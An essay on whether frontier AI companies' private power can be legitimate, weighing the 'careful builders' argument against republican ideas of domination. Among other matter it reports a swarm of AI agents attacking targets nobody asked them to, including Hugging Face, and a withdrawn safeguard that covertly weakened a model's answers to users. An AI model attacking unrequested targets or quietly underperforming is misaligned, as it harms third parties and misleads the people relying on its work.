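# Private power over frontier AI: are good intentions and competence enough to make it legitimate?

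## What power the AI companies hold, and what it means for power to be legitimate

Frontier AI companies train and control AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are only a few, the best known being Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each mostly decides for itself what its systems can do and who may use them. Legitimacy is the moral standing to decide for others. Political philosophers have mostly asked about the legitimacy of states and, more recently, of bodies such as the World Trade Organization. People now ask the same question about AI companies, including some of the companies' own leaders.

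Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a television interviewer in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. The interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, according to Fortune (2025). In a later interview, reported by Fortune (2026) in February, he said that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". *Sam Altman voices fears* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in August that Altman had also expressed worry that too few people could end up controlling AI. Such candour is unusual among powerful people, but it doesn't settle whether they are entitled to their power.

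### Decisions made inside the companies

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman says private firms make the most consequential choices about frontier AI: what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), he adds that these firms are based in a few countries and answer to "a handful of men". Five kinds of decision matter most, and each has a recent example.

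- What to train. The leading companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. "No one voted for this," objects the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*.
- How fast to go. When President Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September 2026, some people were calling for a slowdown, as Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes. Whether to slow down is still largely each company's own choice.
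- Which values a model follows. Developers write down how a model should behave and what it should refuse, then train it accordingly. Anthropic calls its document for the model Claude a constitution. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats such texts as rules that condition speech and access across the world.
- Who gets access, and for what. Early in 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense quarrelled in public because Amodei did not want the military to use Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.
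- When to release a model, hold it back or withdraw it, and what to disclose in the meantime. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Governments took part in the last of these. The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published describes prompt reports to the US government and close consultation on what to disclose and when. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe officials and companies coordinating their messages to calm a public alarmed by a week of conflicting warnings. But the government became involved after the companies had built the models and examined what they could do.

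This division of labour is fairly new. Chesterman's earlier essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) traces the kind of model behind ChatGPT to publicly funded universities. By 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Chesterman compares today's technology giants with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. He grants that they have less economic and military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. One important difference is that the East India Company could coerce people directly, whereas an AI company mostly sets the terms on which other people act.

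### Power that comes from position

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, called that kind of power structural power, the ability to shape the framework within which others must choose. She describes it as "the power to decide how things shall be done" in a passage from *States and Markets* (1988) that Gwynn reproduces in *Susan Strange*. Relational power, by contrast, is the ability of one party to get another to do something it does not want to do. An AI company uses relational power when it threatens to cut off a customer unless the customer drops a lawsuit. If the same company changes the price or usage rules of a model on which thousands of businesses have built their products, it exercises structural power over firms it may never have heard of, and it need not intend anything towards them.

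Strange traced structural power to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. People hold structural power through knowledge when they can "wholly or partially limit or decide the terms of access to it". She thought this source of power was the hardest to reconcile with the view that states have authority over markets, because it may lie partly beyond the reach of any political authority. In a later book, *The Retreat of the State*, quoted in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025), she went further and described a "growing diffusion of authority to other institutions and associations".

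Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, reached a related conclusion by looking at democratic states. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* sets out the argument of Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, business executives decide where to invest, what technology to use and how to organise work. Consumers can refuse a product, but producers decide what to offer. Jobs, prices and growth depend on the executives' decisions, and voters punish governments when jobs and growth disappear. A government cannot order a firm to invest and can only offer inducements, so officials defer to business on a great many matters. Lindblom wrote that an official who grants business its privileged position "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so." He concluded that the large corporation does not fit democratic theory, because business executives and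 government officials both run public affairs but voters can hold only the government to account through elections.

Blokland gives the example of Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, for which the state had to change zoning plans, arrange water in a dry region and have a railway station moved. But business does not always win. In *Conspicuous Corporation*, Mitchell starts from Lindblom and examines American cases in which firms tried and failed to shape policy.

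Much about frontier AI fits these two accounts. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), only a handful of companies can afford the computing hardware and data needed for training, and users' data then help the leaders improve their models and attract more users. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies Strange's idea directly, arguing that whoever controls the infrastructure affects which capabilities others can develop and which applications are profitable. States have become dependent too. Chesterman points out that large parts of the economy now rely on these firms' success. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed to aligning their own digital laws with human rights, but only "called on" technology companies to respect those rights. A model's trained behaviour also works as a body of rules. If a developer decides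 that a model should not discuss a subject, the decision applies in every conversation, including conversations with people who have never read the policy.

Other features fit less well. The companies have rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes advantages that eliminate competition over time, but the cryptography episode is evidence against any simple version of that claim. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so neither could have kept them secret just by staying silent, and they warned in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". People who choose among a few suppliers still choose within a framework that those suppliers set, though each supplier has less room to dictate terms than a monopolist would.

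Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter these open-weight models, and the developer can no longer decide who has access or take the models back. But the developer chose whether to publish the weights in the first place, and it still has the means to train the next model.

Law also gives states structural power in Strange's sense. US export controls on advanced chips, for example, determine who can obtain the hardware for frontier training. Chesterman cites these controls as evidence that some states remain strong, but also as a warning about how quickly such power can lapse. The Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, and its successor declined to enforce the rule. Strange did not contrast states with firms as sharply as later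 writers sometimes do. She concluded in 1988 that both the US government and the corporations dependent on it had kept their structural power. The AI companies hold a large share of the power to set the framework, alongside governments that need them and could still obstruct them.

### What legitimacy is, and what it is not

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two senses of legitimacy that public argument often blurs. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. Buchanan and Keohane focus on the normative sense. Abiri studies the sociological sense, which is better called perceived legitimacy. Perceived legitimacy matters in practice because people cooperate more readily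 with rules they think are rightful, but a population can be wrong about who is entitled to rule it.

Authority is a right to decide that gives others a reason to comply or defer. That reason must be content-independent, meaning that it holds whether or not one thinks the particular rule is good. Buchanan and Keohane's example is a club, whose members have reason to follow the rules because they agreed to. A business that signs Anthropic's terms of service is in much the same position. Much of the difficulty about AI companies concerns the larger group of people whose jobs, bank security or news depend on a model but who have signed nothing, and so lack that reason to comply.

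Power can be legal without being legitimate, though people confuse the two. A frontier AI company may break no law in training a model, but where no law covers the decision, nobody has decided that the company should be the one to make it. Buchanan and Keohane argue similarly that international bodies are not legitimate just because states created them under international law. Many states are tyrannies, and their consent cannot confer legitimacy they never had.

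Popularity is also different from legitimacy. Even if heavy use of a product counts as consent, consent confers little legitimacy when refusing would be ruinous. Buchanan and Keohane make this point about weak democracies that join the WTO because staying out would hurt them too much. A small firm that adopts AI because all its competitors have done so faces a milder form of the same pressure.

Being good at the job doesn't give a company the right to do it, either. Abiri points to social media platforms, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise but still faced a crisis over why a handful of firms should set the conditions of public speech. He expects the same to happen with AI, even if the systems work exactly as their makers hope.

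Legitimacy is also a weaker standard than justice. An institution can be unjust in some respects and still have the right to rule, in which case the proper response is to reform it rather than reject it.

A bakery can choose its bread without anyone's mandate, because people who dislike the bread can shop elsewhere. A frontier AI company does need legitimacy, because its models affect people who never chose to deal with it and who disagree deeply about what the models should do. Scale alone would not justify treating the two companies differently. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein, 2011) takes up a version of this question. It asks whether non-state rule-makers must meet different requirements from intergovernmental ones, and looks for the answer partly in the communities that have to accept the rules.

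### Three families of standard

Most proposed standards of legitimacy fall into three groups. The first is authorisation, an act or procedure by which the people affected, or their representatives, give someone the power to decide. This standard explains why an elected mayor may close a street but a resident with better judgement about traffic may not. It is hard to apply when the people affected live all over the world. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that global institutions can meet a fully democratic version of it, because no worldwide political community exists to authorise them.

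Other standards are based on results, so that power is legitimate if it serves people better than the feasible alternatives would. A defender of capable and careful companies can appeal to these standards, but to apply them, outsiders need to know both what a company is doing and what would happen without it.

The remaining family of views bases legitimacy on fair procedure and accountability. Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can impose consequences. Buchanan and Keohane break it into standards, the information needed to apply them, and sanctions. It also matters who holds the powerful to account. They observe that the World Bank was for a long time highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, which did little for the people living under its policies. AI executives already answer to investors and boards, but this may likewise do little for the people their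 decisions affect. Abiri raises another doubt, using the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Such procedures can make the *use* of a power less arbitrary without explaining why the company should hold it.

Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, the Complex Standard, draws on all three families. A global institution should have the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights. It should also meet three substantive conditions: it must not persist in serious injustice, must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly improve on, and must act in line with its declared procedures and goals. It must also give outsiders the information they need to judge whether it meets these requirements and to challenge the terms on which they hold it to account. Persistent secrecy counts against an institution, much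 as a seller's refusal to let a mechanic inspect a used car counts against the car.

The more of the three substantive conditions an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. In extraordinary circumstances, an institution that fails a condition may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough and it has the will and the means to correct itself. This exception matters for AI because the defence of careful companies relies heavily on how bad the alternatives are. But the standard was designed for institutions created by states, and a private company starts without the consent that the WTO or the International Monetary Fund can at least claim.

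### Can a motive supply what is missing?

Legitimacy depends on the relation between a power-holder and the people affected, while a motive is a fact about one person. Suppose Amodei retired tomorrow and someone less scrupulous took over with the same powers. Users, governments and bystanders would have the same means they have today of refusing, correcting or removing whoever is in charge. If the company's power were legitimate before the change and illegitimate after it, the only difference would be one person's character.

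Character could still matter to legitimacy. Good motives might make good results more likely, or lead an executive to accept outside checks. People might also choose to entrust power to someone because they trust that person's motives. In Buchanan and Keohane's account, outsiders infer motives and competence from conduct. When an institution keeps departing from its own procedures, they have reason to think its officials untrustworthy or incompetent. The rest of the argument depends on whether a good motive can help justify power by itself, or only through results, checks or consent.

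Agreeing that legitimacy matters does not settle whether AI companies' power is legitimate. According to Castro, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that no society should give up its legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of "efficiency or security". Lovely replied that a truly democratic approach to AI is incompatible with what Amodei is trying to build.

There are four positions on whether good intentions and competence make this power legitimate. The first is that powerful AI is coming whoever builds it, so it is better to have careful people at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. The second, held by republican political philosophers, is that people are wronged when they are subject to a power they have no share in controlling, even if its holder never misuses it. They call this wrong "domination". The third is that knowing more than others does not give anyone a right to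 decide for them. Defenders of the fourth compare the possible holders of the power. Some think private companies are safer than the state, and others would spread the capability so widely that neither companies nor the state could dominate.

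## The case for careful builders at the frontier

Anthropic builds AI even though it describes the technology as potentially one of the most dangerous in history. In a statement that Lawfare reproduces, the company calls this "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the position to developers who care less about safety. Dario Amodei explained this reasoning in several long essays during 2026. By "powerful AI" he means systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks and can run as millions of copies.

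The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whether or not any particular company takes part.
2. How dangerous it is depends on how its makers build it.
3. Careful companies at the frontier can develop safety methods, set standards that rivals adopt and tell the public about the dangers.
4. So the world is safer with careful companies at the frontier than without them.

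In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that somebody will build powerful AI. The recipe is so simple, he wrote, that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company stayed out, its rivals would build it "nearly as fast". Even if the democracies agreed to halt, authoritarian states would continue, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. Anthropic also holds that democracies must lead in AI, because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for everyone else.

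The main theme of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is that the risks of AI depend on how companies build it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, but doubts that good engineering and moderate caution are enough to make superintelligence safe.

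The argument depends mostly on the claim that somebody will build powerful AI anyway. Even if careful work halved the danger, not building it at all might be safer still, so the argument needs a reason to rule that option out. It also needs others to build it "nearly as fast" without the company, because a ten-year delay would be a strong reason to stay out. This is plausible if a single American company stays out, since its rivals are usually only months behind. It is less certain if all the democracies do, because Amodei himself puts China several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity.

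### The race to the top

Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean the way one careful company can improve the others, not a rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. It starts when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice that other companies lack. Some job candidates choose Anthropic because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he reports, the other companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it, and presents it as a counterweight to the commercial pressure to cut corners.

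Most of the evidence is Amodei's own experience of hiring, but there is a recent public example. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, work inside the company. Altman said the same weekend that OpenAI would match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). OpenAI copied the promise quickly, but matching the practice is harder, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want outside scrutiny after a serious incident involving its AI agents in July.

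The mechanism also favours practices that recruits can see and describe, so a company that spent heavily on a tedious internal check might get little credit for it. Mowshowitz has a related worry that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what matters to recruits.

Amodei admits to "a real tension". The race to the top works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether Anthropic has made the world safer depends on which effect is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic. If its example cuts that by three percentage points by making rivals safer, while the faster race adds one, Anthropic has lowered the risk to 8%, but if the faster race adds five, it has raised the risk to 12%.

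Nobody can measure either effect directly, because that would require observing a world without Anthropic. Amodei thinks the company's record validates the strategy, and says it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz is unconvinced. He questions why Anthropic races so hard to be first when Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still raise others' standards. He also considers the standard that Anthropic is setting "woefully inadequate".

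### What Amodei asked for during 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the actors that might use AI to seize power. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres. He puts AI companies next, which is "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one. They control data centres, know best how to use the models and have daily contact with up to hundreds of millions of people, whom they could in principle brainwash. They mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". Amodei finds this somewhat reassuring, because a company that tried to build the tools of an autocracy would break the law or at least attract suspicion.

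He concluded that the public should watch AI companies carefully. He doubted that ordinary corporate governance, which protects shareholders and prevents fraud, was up to the task. He suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products as propaganda for themselves. He also wanted laws, starting with ones that require companies to be open about their safety practices. But he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

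By June, Amodei no longer thought openness was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before they fly. He proposed compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed. In August he wrote on social media that AI naturally tends to concentrate power, because models improve as their developers spend more on them. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei wanted rules to "institutionally constrain the power of the frontier AI companies".

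In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the July incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over computers across the whole internet.

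He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that even an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies let evaluators work inside them, that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Some agreements between rival companies would be legally difficult without government support.

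The November essay turned much of this into five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, through a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions.
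- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build the next.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

"No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," Amodei wrote, because a single company that defected could put the public at risk. He also wanted federal law to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

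Amodei went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable in January to demanding a slower pace in September. The reversal is smaller than it sounds, because he had already suggested in January that export controls on chips could hold authoritarian states back for a few years and that democracies could use this time to build more carefully. In November he still called a halt or a pause "infeasible and undesirable". But the change affects the argument for building. If companies and governments can agree on a slower pace, then the warning that others will build "nearly as fast" describes what happens when each company decides alone, rather than a fixed fact about the technology.

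### The same reasoning at OpenAI and Google

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's November essay, OpenAI also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI puts more faith in competition than Amodei does, saying that it "helps prevent a concentration of power". Stan's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (2026) reported in July that Altman had also presented the race as one between democracies and authoritarian states. When Altman backed Amodei's call for pacing in September, he accepted that a greater focus on safety would have downsides but thought it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

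Altman spoke more frankly at a staff meeting, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of a story in The Information. He discussed three ways to govern superintelligence. He preferred an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The second option was a merger of the main AI labs. He firmly opposed the third, which was for one company to get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. But he also told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for others to agree.

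Altman reportedly called the merger the "Demis plan", apparently after Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Huxiu also reports that Google has joined OpenAI and Anthropic in setting up a standards body for frontier AI, though the companies disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. This suggests, though only indirectly, that Google DeepMind accepts some shared standards while it keeps building.

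### Permission to build and entitlement to decide

The argument for careful builders supports, at most, the claim that careful people may build powerful AI. People often confuse this with the separate claim that those builders are entitled to decide for everyone how the AI behaves, how fast it arrives and who can use it.

Suppose a river is rising and a farmer with an excavator starts building a levee without asking anyone. He may be right to start if nobody else will build one properly. But that does not give him the right to decide whose fields take the diverted water, even if he knows more about levees than all his neighbours.

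Amodei claims permission to build frontier AI but not a right to rule. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts that, just before he answered "No one. Honestly, no one" on television, he said his discomfort was one reason he had always argued for regulation. In his February interview he also saw "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading these companies, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026). If he thinks luck helped put him in charge, he is hardly claiming a right to rule. His September essay says that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala) reports that Altman repeated his warning about power in the hands of a few that same month.

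Even if Anthropic claims no entitlement to its power, it still exercises that power when it chooses its models' values and release dates, and every new frontier model changes the risks for people who never agreed to it. The case for careful builders therefore makes most sense as a claim to hold power provisionally, until public institutions can take over the decisions that affect everyone. If so, supporting binding law is essential to the justification, and a careful company that resisted such law would lose much of its case.

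Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that Amodei's support for law goes far enough. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the industry should not shape its own regulation. A company that says it has no right to decide, but then writes the rules, has kept much of that right. Karpf goes too far, though, when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had already asked in June for the government to have the power to block models.

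### Can every builder make the same argument?

Any competitor that considers itself careful can use this argument. Amodei left OpenAI over safety disagreements and founded Anthropic. Altman now tells his staff that OpenAI must not fall behind rivals such as Anthropic. Each company can cite the other as the reason it must keep going, and companies that all believe they are careful might race as hard as careless ones would.

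William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, compares building frontier AI to the Manhattan Project, whose participants also had plausible arguments for creating a lesser horror to prevent a greater one. He prefers to follow principles that limit the damage if his view of the world is wrong, because the belief that one must win a dangerous race may be "a hubristic self-delusion".

Defenders can reply that the argument covers only companies that are careful, not those that merely believe they are. They can add that rivals who adopt real safeguards to back up their claims are doing what the race to the top should make them do. This is a good reply, but it requires someone other than the company to judge how careful it is. Embedded evaluators and government testing are supposed to make that possible. Once permission to build depends on these outside judgments, the founders' confidence in their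 own motives matters little.

Another objection is that the argument excuses acceleration. If leading the field helps safety, a lab always has a reason to train its next model, because falling behind would reduce its influence. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and observes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

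Anthropic answers that it has started to slow down. In November it announced that it had delayed pretraining, the main early stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called this a substantial delay when American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Such steps put a company at some disadvantage, but they don't show whether it will keep to them when the disadvantage grows.

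The 14 days are much shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, citing a Reuters report. Amodei could fairly answer that a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, whereas a law would hold them all back equally. But if so, Anthropic's restraint alone can slow the field only slightly, and most of the slowdown he wants would have to come from rules that also bind his competitors.

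## The case that uncontrolled power is wrong whatever its holder intends

Roman republicans held that a slave with a kind master was still a slave. The master might never beat him or even give him an order, but the slave could do as he liked only while the master allowed it. Philip Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) builds a theory of political freedom on this case. Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, calls the slave's condition domination and defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody holds uncontrolled power over you.

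Pettit finds milder versions of the kindly master in modern life, such as a husband to whom law or custom gives powers that his wife lacks, or an employer who can dismiss staff at will. These people may be generous and may even wish they did not have the power, but their wives and employees still depend on that goodwill lasting. Amodei resembles the reluctant master, since he says his own power makes him uncomfortable. On Pettit's account, that discomfort does not make the people affected by Amodei's decisions any less dependent on him.

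### What makes power dominating

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought a person was free in a choice if every option was open to them, including the ones they didn't want. Pettit adds the requirement that no one else have the power to close an option whenever they like.

Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) sets out the conditions for uncontrolled power. One agent, either a person or an organisation, must be able to interfere with another's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. The agent must be able to do this more or less at will, without anyone effectively checking it, and must know that it can. The other person need not know, and could learn only years later that they had been living under another's power.

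Domination matters most when it affects what Pettit calls the basic liberties, the choices a person needs to live well in their society, such as speaking, associating with others, changing jobs and making contracts. The list changes with technology. Access to a frontier model is probably not on it yet, but might be if most skilled work came to require one. Domination also comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and nobody needs total power over a person to dominate them.

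Pettit offers two tests of whether power is under enough control. The eyeball test is for private relationships: can the weaker party look the stronger in the eye without good reason for fear or deference? This does not require complete protection, because social norms or the prospect of disgrace may be enough to restrain the stronger party. The tough-luck test is for governments. People who lose by a decision should be able to regard it as bad luck, rather than as the work of someone hostile or indifferent to them. Pettit thinks they can do so if they share equally in three kinds of control:

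- Disciplinary control limits what officials can do in the first place, through the rule of law, entrenched rights and a duty to justify decisions by reasons that all sides accept as relevant.
- Contestatory control lets people challenge decisions in the courts, the media and the streets, for which they need to know what officials are doing.
- Selectional control lets people choose who governs, through elections or, for specialised bodies such as courts, through appointments under strict conditions.

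An AI company meets these standards only in part. The public has no selectional control, because investors and boards choose the executives. It has some contestatory control through journalists, lawsuits and customers' complaints, and whatever disciplinary control the law provides.

Republicans disagree about who must control power. Frank Lovett, a political theorist who has often written with Pettit, thinks that effective rules are enough to stop power from being arbitrary. In his later work, Pettit argues that the people subject to the power must share in controlling it. If a government agency could block dangerous models under a fixed procedure, as Amodei now proposes, Lovett would have much less to object to, but Pettit would still ask who controls the agency.

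### Older arguments about good rulers

Immanuel Kant argued in a 1793 essay on theory and practice that a government which cared for its subjects as a father cares for his children would be the worst despotism imaginable. Even if it never turned cruel, he thought, such a government would treat adults as minors who must wait for someone else to decide how they should be happy. His objection applies more to an AI model that withholds medical information for the user's own good than to one that refuses to help build a weapon, because the second refusal protects third parties.

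In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill attacked the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He argued that even under a good and all-seeing despot, people would have nothing important to decide, so they would lose the habit of thinking about public affairs and much of their energy. But Mill thought despotism was legitimate over peoples he considered unready to rule themselves. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years and defended its government of India when Parliament was about to end it. His exception requires someone to judge which peoples are ready, and in India the rulers made that judgment.

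David Hume wrote in 1741 that anyone designing a constitution should suppose "every man" to be "a knave", interested only in private gain. He admitted that this was false as a description of people, but thought it sound in politics because a concern for honour restrains people much less in a group than alone. Members of a group can count on their own side's approval for whatever serves the common cause. This seems a real danger in a company whose staff share a mission and believe that the world is safer if they succeed.

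James Madison applied the same suspicion to the design of government in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), which defended the proposed US constitution. He saw elections as the main control over government, but also wanted each branch to have the means and motive to resist the others. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and if angels governed, nobody would need to control them.

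### Insurance and status

Hume and Madison recommend controls as insurance. A good leader may leave, or come to equate the company's interests with humanity's, and existing controls would limit the damage. Controls are less valuable the better a leader's character and the more secure their position, and Madison's remark about angels implies that perfect rulers would need none.

For Pettit, dependence is a wrong in itself. If angels governed a city and its inhabitants had no way to question or remove them, the city might be run superbly, but its people would live as they do only by the angels' permission. This argument, about people's status, would hold even if good motives were guaranteed. Mill's would too, but he was worried about what happens to people's abilities, a harm that a good enough result might outweigh.

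Such a guarantee is hard to specify. If courts or voters could enforce it, the power would already be under control, and if it rested only on the ruler's character, people would still be relying on the ruler. Pettit does concede that an agent's ability to interfere varies with how "psychologically congenial" the agent finds interference, so a deeply scrupulous executive may dominate people somewhat less than a ruthless one with the same legal powers.

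The status argument relies heavily on people's intuitions about the kindly master, and that case may mislead them. Even a kindly master can sell the slave, and the law gives the slave no standing to complain. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's observation that the wrongness of slavery is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that it has several causes, each sufficient alone. So the intuition that even a well-treated slave is wronged may not carry over to a software company that depends on one supplier. For frontier AI, the insurance argument is enough to justify outside control, since nobody can guarantee anyone's motives for decades. The status argument is needed to answer someone who says that a particular company has proved itself trustworthy and should therefore be left alone.

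### The safeguard that users could not see

An episode in June 2026 shows how a company with a serious safety motive can use this sort of power. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and said in its launch post that three kinds of request would go to an older model, Opus 4.8: those about cybersecurity, those about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. It promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs."

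The system card, a safety report published with the model, described a fourth safeguard that the launch post left out. It applied to requests for help developing frontier AI, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Under the original wording, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the safeguard "will not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would become less effective instead of handing the request to another model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

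A changelog dated 11 June in Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records that the original safeguard was replaced. The card still includes the company's confirmation that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", meaning that it altered the model's abilities while the model was in use. Anthropic had interviewed its own models about the planned safeguard during development, and considered their central concerns resolved by the launch. Most of the researchers whose work the safeguard might affect could learn of it only from the published card.

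Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards, and its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, and making it robust takes time. An invisible one could be narrower, with few false alarms, and let the company launch sooner.

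Many researchers were furious. Within about two days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would send flagged requests openly to Opus 4.8 and give software that calls the model directly a reason for the refusal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, notes that the restriction itself remained. Anthropic defended it partly on national security grounds, since it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up.

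In Pettit's terms, the first version was interference by misrepresentation. A researcher who asked Fable 5 for help might receive a deliberately weakened answer and take it for the model's best. The policy was disclosed in the published system card, which makes this less serious than a secret policy would have been, but a user who found the disclosure among more than 300 pages still wouldn't know which answers to distrust. The second version restricts the same choice openly. Nobody has a basic liberty to use one company's product to build a rival to it, so neither version made anyone a slave. The first version did a narrower but still important harm by making it harder for users to know what they were getting and act accordingly.

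The reversal ended the hidden interference but not the domination, because Anthropic can still decide what the model will hold back, from whom and for what reason, and it needed nobody's agreement to impose the safeguard or to change it. Anthropic did, however, act at least partly in response to public anger, and Pettit counts the fear of disgrace as a check on power. The check worked because Anthropic had itself published the policy and because those affected included well-known researchers with large audiences. People with less influence, or facing a company that disclosed less, could not count on the same result.

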